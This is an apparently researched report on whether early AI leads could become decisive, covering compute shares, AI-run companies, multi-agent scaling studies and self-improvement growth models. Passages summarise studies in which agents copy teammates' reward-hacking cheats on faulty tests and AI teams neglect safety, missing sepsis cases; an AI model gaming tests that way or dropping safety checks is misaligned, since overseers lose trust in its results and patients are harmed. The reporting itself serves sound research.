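Each developer's share of the world's AI compute is harder to estimate, because cloud companies own much of it and rent it to several developers at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and projected $770 billion for the year. That money pays for chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent as well as chips that Google uses for its own models, so we can't use the total to work out which developer has the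 most compute. To have ten times as much compute as each of four equal rivals, a company would need 71% of the five companies' total, and to have a hundred times as much, it would need 96%.

A lead of that size would take longer to close than an equal lead in time horizon. In the same newsletter, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's capacity would need 20 to 25 months to reach the leader's current level, compared with 12 months for a tenfold lead in time horizon. Renting the difference could be difficult, because demand is growing even faster, by their estimate about tenfold a year.

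## What could a company of AI agents do that a company of people cannot?

More computing power lets a company run more AI agents, but ten times as many agents won't necessarily produce ten times as much. Among human firms, size explains little of the variation in productivity. The argument that an AI-run company would be different rests on things it could do with software workers but not with people, such as copying the best ones.

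### Copying, merging and selecting

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and describes five advantages that a company of AI workers would have. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how AI-run companies will work.

The most basic advantage of AI agents is that a company can copy them. Google cannot hire a million engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its best-known programmers, but it could run a million copies of an AI with the same skills. Copying also makes more expensive training worthwhile. Suppose it costs $1 million to train one human expert. An AI-run company could spend $100 million training one agent and then run 100,000 copies, at a training cost of $1,000 each. It could also copy its managers, or a whole team that had worked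 well together. Patel imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers, reviewing every change to its code and answering every customer. He thinks this would end the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own goals instead of their employer's.

A company of AI agents could merge what its copies learn into a central AI. This AI could absorb what every copy had learned from its customers and projects, through written summaries or changes to its own weights, whereas a human chief executive sees filtered reports. The company could then distil the central AI into specialised copies, such as a data-centre operator that knows every component of its building.

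A company could also buy better judgement by spending more on computing. Patel suggests that Google might find it worth spending $100 billion a year to run an AI chief executive that could simulate a thousand strategies before choosing one. A human executive could not do millions of hours of planning in a year at any salary. The gain would depend on how well the AI can predict customers and regulators, since running a thousand simulations helps little if they all share the same wrong assumption.

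AI-run companies could evolve because they could copy themselves, which Branwen argues human corporations cannot do. An AI-run company could start 100 copies of a successful division in different industries, close the ones that did badly, and copy the best again.

### Superorganisms

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, made a related argument 15 years earlier in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He considered software models of particular human brains, called emulations. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent software in general.

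Because its members are willing to be deleted, the group could use them in ways that people would refuse. It could save an emulation at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best students as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test one copy's loyalty exhaustively and then trust the others, replacing each before its values had time to change.

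Shulman expected competition to magnify small advantages. If companies can copy workers freely, they will keep making copies until a worker earns only enough to pay for the hardware it runs on. A slightly more productive group can then pay slightly more for hardware, and its competitors can no longer afford to run.

A company that rents a language model already gets some of these gains, because it can start every job from the same saved state and the model doesn't need sleep. The severalfold gain from always using a fresh worker is therefore mostly an advantage over people, since competitors that use AI have it too.

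The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He doubted that a company could both specialise its copies and merge them. Once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains from coordination that Shulman attributed to shared values. He expected organisations of emulations to be at most somewhat larger than today's, and saw no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

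### Would one company absorb the economy?

Patel asks why an AI-run company would ever buy anything from another firm if it could copy a worker to do the job. In the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm, companies exist because using the market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a contract, so it is sometimes cheaper to have their own staff do the work. The lower a company's internal coordination costs, the larger it can grow. AI agents that share everything they know would make those costs very low, so Patel expects much larger companies.

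But AI could also make it cheaper to use the market. Suppose a company can coordinate a job internally for $30 or contract it out for $40, so it does the job itself. If AI cuts the internal cost to $3 and the cost of contracting to $2, the company should contract the job out, even though its internal cost has fallen by 90%. Coase's theory predicts one giant firm only if AI lowers the cost of coordinating work inside companies by more than the cost of contracting between them.

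*Worse Together* (2026) compared, in four environments, giving each of several users a separate agent with having one agent coordinate for all of them. The separate agents often did worse because some stopped participating, left work unfinished or never received a request. The size of the gap, and which approach did better, depended on the model and the environment. The study did not compare companies with markets.

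Patel has a different reason to doubt that a single "gigafirm" would take over. Drawing on Branwen, he argues that planning inside a company can be more efficient than market competition in the short run, but that it needs an outside measure of success. In a market economy, that measure is profit and loss. A division that sells only to other divisions of the same company can look successful on internal measures long after outside customers would have left. As a company grows, outside customers directly test a smaller share of its work. Patel also expects the principal-agent problem between shareholders and top managers to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

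### How much do extra agents add?

Even if a company can copy its best worker without limit, each additional copy may add less than the one before. A common way to describe this, also used in models of research and economic growth, is

output = constant × N^λ

where N is the number of agents working at once and λ measures the parallel returns. If λ is 1, doubling the agents doubles output. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises output by only 41%. To multiply output by g, a company needs g^(1/λ) times as many agents.

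| λ | Agents needed for 10x output | Output per agent | Agents needed for 100x output | Output per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10x | 100% | 100x | 100% |
| 0.9 | 13x | 77% | 167x | 60% |
| 0.7 | 27x | 37% | 720x | 14% |
| 0.5 | 100x | 10% | 10,000x | 1% |

The columns for output per agent show how adding agents affects productivity. If every agent costs the same to run, a company with λ = 0.5 must spend 100 times as much to produce ten times as fast, so its productivity per dollar falls to a tenth. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends judging a larger group of agents by what each extra agent adds relative to its cost.

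λ depends on the work. Agents that answer separate customers hardly need one another, so λ should be close to 1 until the company runs out of customers. It is lower when all the agents work on one problem, because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, describes this limit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel. If p is 0.9, even an infinite number of agents would finish only ten times as fast as one. For a hundredfold speed-up, at most 1% of the work can be sequential. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested this with teams of agents on small programming jobs, such as writing a mathematics library. Teams generally gained more on highly parallel jobs, as the law predicts, although the results differed between models. Making each agent faster also shortens the sequential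 part of a job, which adding agents cannot do.

Copies can also duplicate one another's thinking. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent opinions a team contains. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, a team of N agents is worth

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.5, a team of 30 is worth 1.9 agents, and no team is worth more than two. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that debated their answers produced no more variety than a single agent. On arithmetic word problems, 30 agents that could not see one another's answers to the same problem were worth about six, but debate reduced this to 1.8. Mixing different models helped, whereas changing how the agents communicated did not.

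This is the closest we have to a measurement of λ for AI agents, but it measures variety instead of output, and agents lose nothing by agreeing when their answer is right. Bertalanič and Fortuna also used mostly small models, far weaker than today's best. Still, their result is a problem for the plan to fill a company with copies of its best engineer, because the copies would all tend to miss the same things.

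### Experiments with small teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team, which differed in whether the agents had a coordinator and whether they could talk to one another. The study covered 260 combinations, and a team got the same total computing budget as a single agent.

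On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely by task. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better on financial analysis, where one agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news. Their success rate was 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three steps. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, and used up its budget on messages.

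Teams helped least where a single agent was already good. Once one agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks, adding others tended to make the results worse. This pattern held up best in Kim and colleagues' statistical checks. If it continues to hold, teams will help less on a given task as models improve, though better models will also make harder tasks worth attempting.

Coordination overhead also grew quickly with team size. The total number of reasoning turns rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled the total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in teams that built web applications, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams.

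These results are better evidence about how to organise a fixed amount of computing power than about what a rich company could do, because a company that adds agents would normally add computing power too. Kim and colleagues also used at most nine agents and an average of only 4,800 tokens per attempt, and their models are now more than a year old.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI has used a far larger group of agents on a single problem, which had been open for about 90 years. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

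On September 1, 2026, OpenAI gave several famous problems to separate groups of agents, all running on an unreleased model. It asked some groups to prove that solutions to the fluid equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to the fluid equations and showed them this solution. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, a simple form of the merging that Patel describes. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the final proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

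The agents working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens of output. On average, each agent sent roughly 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. The agents evidently spent most of their time working separately, which may be how such a large group avoided the coordination problems that overwhelmed some of the small teams.

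The cost was low for such an important result. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which would put this problem's share at about $6.5 million.

The run shows that 10,000 agents can work usefully on one problem. We can't tell how much the last 9,900 contributed, because OpenAI didn't report any attempt at the same problem by one agent or by 100. The earlier success with 100 agents can't be used for comparison, because it was on a different problem and its solution helped with the later one. OpenAI also switched to a better version of the model partway through. People chose the problems and decided where to move the agents, so this was not quite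 an AI-run organisation.

### How copies fail together

Patel claims that copies would have no principal-agent problem, but he assumes that a group of agents with the same values will act as a single agent would. Hanson had warned that agents can coordinate poorly even when their values match perfectly, and experiments in 2026 support him.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a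 team wrote the program than when one agent did. Two other models had gaps of about 35 points, and the two weakest had gaps of five points or less.

The main reason was that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished product or to fix a danger they noticed outside their own part. Statistically, these differences explained 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of safety for the whole system, as a human company might. The size of the problem is hard to predict, since Mythos Preview's gap was only three points on a second task, recommending news articles.

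*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents across 12 tasks but followed their ethical guidelines less well. This is evidence that teams are more productive, but perhaps not by as much as it seems, because in the sepsis task, which comes from this study, a program that misses more patients automatically saves more money.

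Sharing what copies learn can spread bad habits as well as good ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them in the shared record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

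This is a small version of the problem Patel raises about very large companies. An internal check approved bad work, and other agents copied it because it had passed. A company that selects its best divisions by such checks and then copies them would copy the cheating too. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in tests with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

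Copies of an AI agent can waste resources by all making the same sensible choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine jobs needed one of two resources, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. When identical agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger resource in all 24 cases. They completed six jobs when they could have completed eight.

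### A lead over human firms is not a lead over rivals

These failures reduce an AI-run company's advantage but don't remove it. No human firm can assemble 10,000 expert mathematicians in a few days, or train one worker and then make 100,000 copies. A tenfold lead over human competitors in speed or cost seems quite possible for work that agents do well.

These advantages largely cancel out between two AI-run companies. Suppose copying, merging and the other methods make any company that uses them 50 times as productive. The first company to adopt them gets a 50-fold lead, but loses it over any rival that does the same. Any remaining lead would come from differences in models, computing power and private knowledge. With equally good models and λ = 0.7, a company with twice as many agents as its rival would produce 1.6 times as much. To produce ten times as much, it would need 27 times as many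 agents. If it had four rivals of equal size, that would take 87% of the five companies' combined computing power.

Private knowledge could be a more lasting advantage. Patel points out that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but would have to steal Tesla's self-driving software and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it. If merging works as he imagines, the company with the most agents would learn from the most customers, and its lead could grow.

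The methods for organising agents are much easier to obtain. Srinivasan and colleagues released the software that ran their teams, and OpenAI published an outline of how it divided up its agents and pooled their ideas. Only OpenAI had the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, but rivals were close behind on related problems. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours about the work of Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI contacted them after finishing and learned that they had already solved a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity.

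## Could early access to self-improving AI turn a small lead into a large one?

Early access to self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one if the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising. Under steady exponential growth, a company three months ahead of an equal rival stays ahead by the same ratio. If the growth rate falls, the ratio shrinks. Growth might accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does some or all of the research that produces better AI. The first company to have it would build its next model using better AI than its rivals had, then use that model to build the one after.

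### The growth equation

Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. λ measures the returns to adding researchers in parallel, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as A rises. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

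Now suppose AI does all the research. If the company has a fixed amount of compute, C, its AI workforce is L = C × A, because better software lets the same chips run more researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The power of A on the right side of the equation is the feedback exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation has an asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite. The equation would stop describing reality at some point before that date, but could be accurate up to that point.

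Ord calls this exponent r, but other researchers use r for the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort. Either measure can be used to determine whether growth accelerates, since p is above 1 exactly when λ/β is. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. If λ/β is 1.4, p is 1.29 when λ is 1 and only 1.14 when λ is 0.5.

### Two identical firms, three months apart

Suppose two firms have the same compute and the same p, and the follower reaches every level of A three months after the leader. We can take the starting pace from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that the next doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months.

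At p = 0.5, the leader starts 1.9x ahead, but its lead falls to 1.3x after a year and 1.1x after three years. At p = 1, the lead stays at 1.6x for as long as the growth continues.

Above p = 1, the lead widens. Solving the growth equation shows that A is proportional to s^(−1/(p−1)), where s is the time left before the asymptote. The follower always has τ more months to go than the leader, so the ratio between them is

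R = (1 + τ/s)^(1/(p−1))

The table gives the results for a three-month lead. Its middle row uses p = 1.39, which follows from the average values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use.

| p | Time left when the lead reaches 10x | Time left at 100x | Leader's own improvement by 10x | By 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.1 months | 2.0 months | 14,000x | 1.7 million x |
| 1.39 | 2.1 months | 18 days | 300x | 7,100x |
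| 2 | 10 days | 1 day | 27x | 300x |

The lead is small for most of this time. At p = 1.39, it starts at 1.5x, takes 17 months to reach 10x, and reaches 100x a month and a half later. The last two columns show how much the leader must have improved its own software by then. A large lead is much harder to reach when p is low, because growth accelerates so gradually that the leader must first improve its software enormously.

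The follower is still only three months behind, no matter how large the ratio gets. A leader with a hundredfold advantage has three months to use it before its rival reaches the same level, or less if the leader's methods leak.

The ratio also measures only how many AI researchers each firm can run on the same chips. Ord calls this kind of growth a labour explosion, since the model leaves out any gain in the researchers' intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because a company could make its AI smarter whenever that helped more.

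### When one firm has more compute

Even a small difference in compute can outweigh a three-month head start. If p = 1.2, λ = 0.7 and the leader starts 1.5 times ahead, a follower with 13% more compute would hold the ratio at 1.5x all the way to the asymptote. With any more compute than that, the follower would overtake the leader.

By the same arithmetic, more chips would give a firm a time lead even if it started level with its rival. With three times the compute, it would reach its asymptote after 16 months, 19 months before the rival.

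When p is below 1, a head start fades but an advantage in compute does not. The long-run ratio between the firms is

R = (compute ratio)^(λ/(1−p))

At λ = p = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so a firm with three times the compute ends up with three times the software efficiency. Since it also has three times the chips, it can then run nine times as many AI researchers. If p is 0.8, the long-run efficiency ratio is 16x, but it takes a long time to reach. If both firms started with equal efficiency and at the same pace as before, the firm with more compute would have 2.6 times the other's efficiency after one year and 7.3 times after five.

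At p = 1, the company with more compute grows at a permanently higher rate. If λ = 0.5 and it has three times its rival's compute, its efficiency would double every 2.6 months and its rival's every 4.5 months. Its lead would reach 10x after 20 months and 100x after 41. In this model, a company that wants a large lead would do better to secure more compute than to start a few months early.

### Estimates of how fast progress could become

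The estimates of λ/β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post by Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill. They used historical data on three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at those values, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it.

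The estimates are uncertain enough to change the answer, since the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which is a rough proxy. Chan and colleagues also point out that AI compute was growing quickly in those years, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Other omissions, such as improvements to models after their main training, could make them too low.

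The average value of λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress, but Jones's model assumes that λ is at most 1. If we reduce λ to 1 and keep β at 1.01, p falls to 0.99 and growth no longer accelerates. If we instead reduce β in proportion to λ, p is 1.28 and growth does accelerate. The same data can therefore support either a shrinking lead or an exploding one, depending on whether we hold β or the ratio λ/β fixed.

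Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their direct estimate for today's AI is about 9% and rising.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. At three years of progress per year, a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at today's pace, or 5.7x in time horizon. At ten years of progress per year, it would equal 30 months, or more than 100x.

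*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives still larger estimates. It estimates that algorithms would improve five times as fast once AI could do the work of the best programmers, and 25 times as fast once it could do the work of the best AI researchers. With superintelligent AI researchers, progress would be 250 times as fast, and eventually 2,000 times as fast.

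These multipliers could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in efficiency. If software normally doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, a company working five times as fast makes 15 months of progress in three, which is a tenfold improvement. A three-month lead would therefore be a tenfold lead at five times today's pace and a hundredfold lead at ten times. *AI 2027*'s second multiplier is well above both of these speeds, but the multipliers are forecasts about AI that doesn't exist yet.

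The leader's advantage might be greatest just after it has automated its research and before its rival has. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast. This is far more than a tenfold lead requires, but the calculation assumes that only a shortage of researchers is holding the company back.

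### Must any gap grow?

The dominance doctrine goes further than most of these estimates. According to Amadori and colleagues, its supporters expect that once AI can do most or all AI research, any lead can only grow, so even a small one would become impossible to overcome.

Whether the gap must grow depends on how we measure it. Suppose the leader goes from 200 to 2,000 on some scale while the follower goes from 100 to 1,000. The difference grows tenfold, but the leader's score is still twice the follower's. Exponential growth alone guarantees only that the difference grows. The ratio grows only if p is above 1 or the leader has some other advantage, such as more compute. If the firms are identical apart from the head start, the lag in months doesn't grow.

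Amadori and colleagues quote several people who expected short leads to become lasting ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from much better AI. That is plausible near the end of the growth curve, where even a few days' lead could be large. Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". No company has pulled away yet, but none has fully automated its research, so the mechanism behind the prediction is untested.

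### Generation time

Ord's main objection to models with an asymptote is that they treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a better AI before that AI can help with the next one. He calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

An asymptote requires infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the time per loop has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. At this rate, they would complete infinitely many doublings in four years. This cannot happen if there is a shortest possible loop, no matter how much each loop achieves.

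Ord thinks such a floor is very likely. A new method for making chips may take decades to develop and better pretraining may take months, while a program that helps an AI use its tools can improve in seconds. But these quick improvements cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so on their own they would soon run out. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, however, that training runs and experiments could get shorter and shorter, because better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past. That would reduce the generation time, but probably not to zero.

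If the generation time levels off at T months and each generation multiplies capability by g, the leader will be g^(τ/T) times as capable as a competitor τ months behind. The table applies this formula to a three-month lead.

| Time per loop | Loops in three months | Lead if each loop adds 10% | If it adds 50% | If it adds 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1.1x | 1.5x | 2x |
| 1 month | 3 | 1.3x | 3.4x | 8x |
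| 1 week | 13 | 3.5x | 195x | 8,200x |

If each round of self-improvement takes as long as today's large training runs, even doubling capability every round gives only a twofold lead. A 50% gain per round is more than enough for a hundredfold lead if rounds take a week. Ord recommends that governments consider making AI companies report how long each round takes, which would also help outsiders judge how large a lead might become.

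A lead can become very large without an asymptote. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this continued, A would be proportional to e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. A would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. On this path, a company with a three-month lead would have 10 times its competitor's A after about nine months and 100 times after about 17. Ord's result therefore rules out the most extreme growth but not a 10x or 100x lead.

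He expects a less dramatic path. Growth would speed up as AI takes over the research and the loops get shorter, then settle into a faster exponential once the loops can't get any shorter, and later level off. The lead would stop widening during the fast exponential phase, but it could already be large by then.

Ord also warns that some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If one company's AI fails on 1% of its tasks and another's on 0.1%, the second goes ten times as long between failures, though its success rate is less than one percentage point higher. He thinks METR's time horizon is roughly this kind of measure, so a sudden tenfold lead in it might partly reflect the leading AI nearing perfect scores on a narrow set of tasks.

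### Do experiments need more compute?

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and the growth equation above leaves out experiments. Whether better thinking can replace experiments is disputed. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of experiments by planning them better. If σ is below 1, adding researchers eventually achieves almost nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

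*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research compute as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Counting raw compute gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. Adjusting for the growing size of the largest models instead gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the paper's model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

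The two results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment close to the size of the largest model became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two estimates may define training differently, but such a large disagreement makes Whitfill and Wu's results hard to trust.

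More efficient algorithms may not solve the problem. They let a company run more experiments of a given size on the same chips, but they also let it train a better model on those chips. If experiments have to grow as fast as the best model to be useful, the two effects cancel out. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, although other methods work only at large scale. How well AI can learn from small experiments is probably the most important unknown in this dispute.

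An intermediate value of σ would slow progress without stopping it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a common formula for combining compute, K, with labour, L:

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on compute, and ρ is negative when compute and labour are hard to substitute for each other, with σ = 1/(1−ρ). If K and L both start at 1 and labour becomes unlimited, research effort rises only to γ^(1/ρ). Forethought gives a maximum speed-up of about 30x for ρ = −0.2, which implies γ is about 0.5.

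With γ = 0.5, the maximum falls to 4x at ρ = −0.5 and 2x at ρ = −1. A three-month lead in software could then reach at most 6.3x and 2.5x respectively, even if ideas got no harder to find. A compute bottleneck as mild as the one in Forethought's example would allow a lead well above 100x between firms with equal compute, but one as strong as either of these would prevent even a 10x lead.

If experiments are the only limit on progress, so that extra researchers add nothing, a head start stops mattering in the long run. One firm's lead over another then approaches their compute ratio raised to the power λ/β. With the average values from Chan and colleagues, a company would need about five times its rival's compute to get ten times ahead.

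### How much better can the software get?

The model also assumes that software can improve indefinitely. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls sustained growth towards an asymptote a strong assumption, because growth in finite systems typically slows into an S-shaped curve long before reaching one. The report adds that nobody knows when AI research would slow in this way.

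*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) projects that training efficiency could improve another 1,000-fold over about a decade if current trends continue. If we take that as a rough limit on software progress, a three-month lead would grow to at most 4.4x at p = 1.2, 22x at p = 1.39 and 330x at p = 2. The true limit could be much higher or lower. These figures also assume that the leader's progress doesn't slow before it reaches the limit, and a gradual slowdown would make them smaller.

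Davidson and Houlden also had to estimate how far software can improve for their forecast. Davidson interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess how large the gains might be. He called the results especially speculative, and agreed with a critic that it would be fair to use a much wider range and give more weight to very dramatic intelligence explosions. The gains could therefore be larger than the forecast assumes, as well as smaller, as sceptics argue.

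Some parts of AI development will reach their limits before others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, no AI can make it more than twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at until the other parts limit overall progress.

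People may also remain a bottleneck. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so a company can't make up for slow human work just by running more copies of its AI on the other tasks. An efficiency gain that lets a company run ten times as many AI researchers may therefore help less than a smaller gain in what those researchers can do.

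When the leader reaches a limit, an identical follower reaches it three months later and the ratio returns to 1. A lasting lead would need something the follower can't get by continuing its research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe one possibility, a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data. This loop would be slower than a software loop, because a company has to wait for customers to pay and suppliers to deliver, but it could turn a temporary lead in software into a lasting lead in compute.

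If AI had to speed up chip-making as well as software, the gains might spread more widely. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that an intelligence explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion that also included chip design and manufacturing would involve many industries and countries, and a single AI company would control only part of it.

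## How much is AI speeding up AI research in 2026?

METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, and that AI may be the main reason. But Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress. Even doubling the pace is much less than a company would need to turn a three-month lead into a tenfold one.

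Some of the numbers that companies publish are much larger than 2x, because they measure different things. A company can report the share of its code that AI writes, how much each engineer produces, how quickly research gets done, or how quickly its models improve. Only the last of these directly indicates whether a lead over rivals will grow.

### From lines of code to AI progress

The share of code written by AI is the least informative measure of how much AI is speeding up research. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, the engineers may be writing a tenth as much as before, or the company may be producing ten times as much code.

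Output per engineer is a more useful measure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code would mean for research. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model,

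research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

so eight times the code gives √8, or 2.8 times the output. This result hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If it replaces other work badly, researchers must be coding about 23 times as fast and spending the time they save on other things. If it replaces other work well, they are coding about five times as fast but spending most of their day on it. Their output rises by 2.75 to 2.91 times in either case.

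Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive but compute for experiments stays the same, research goes only 1.8 times as fast.

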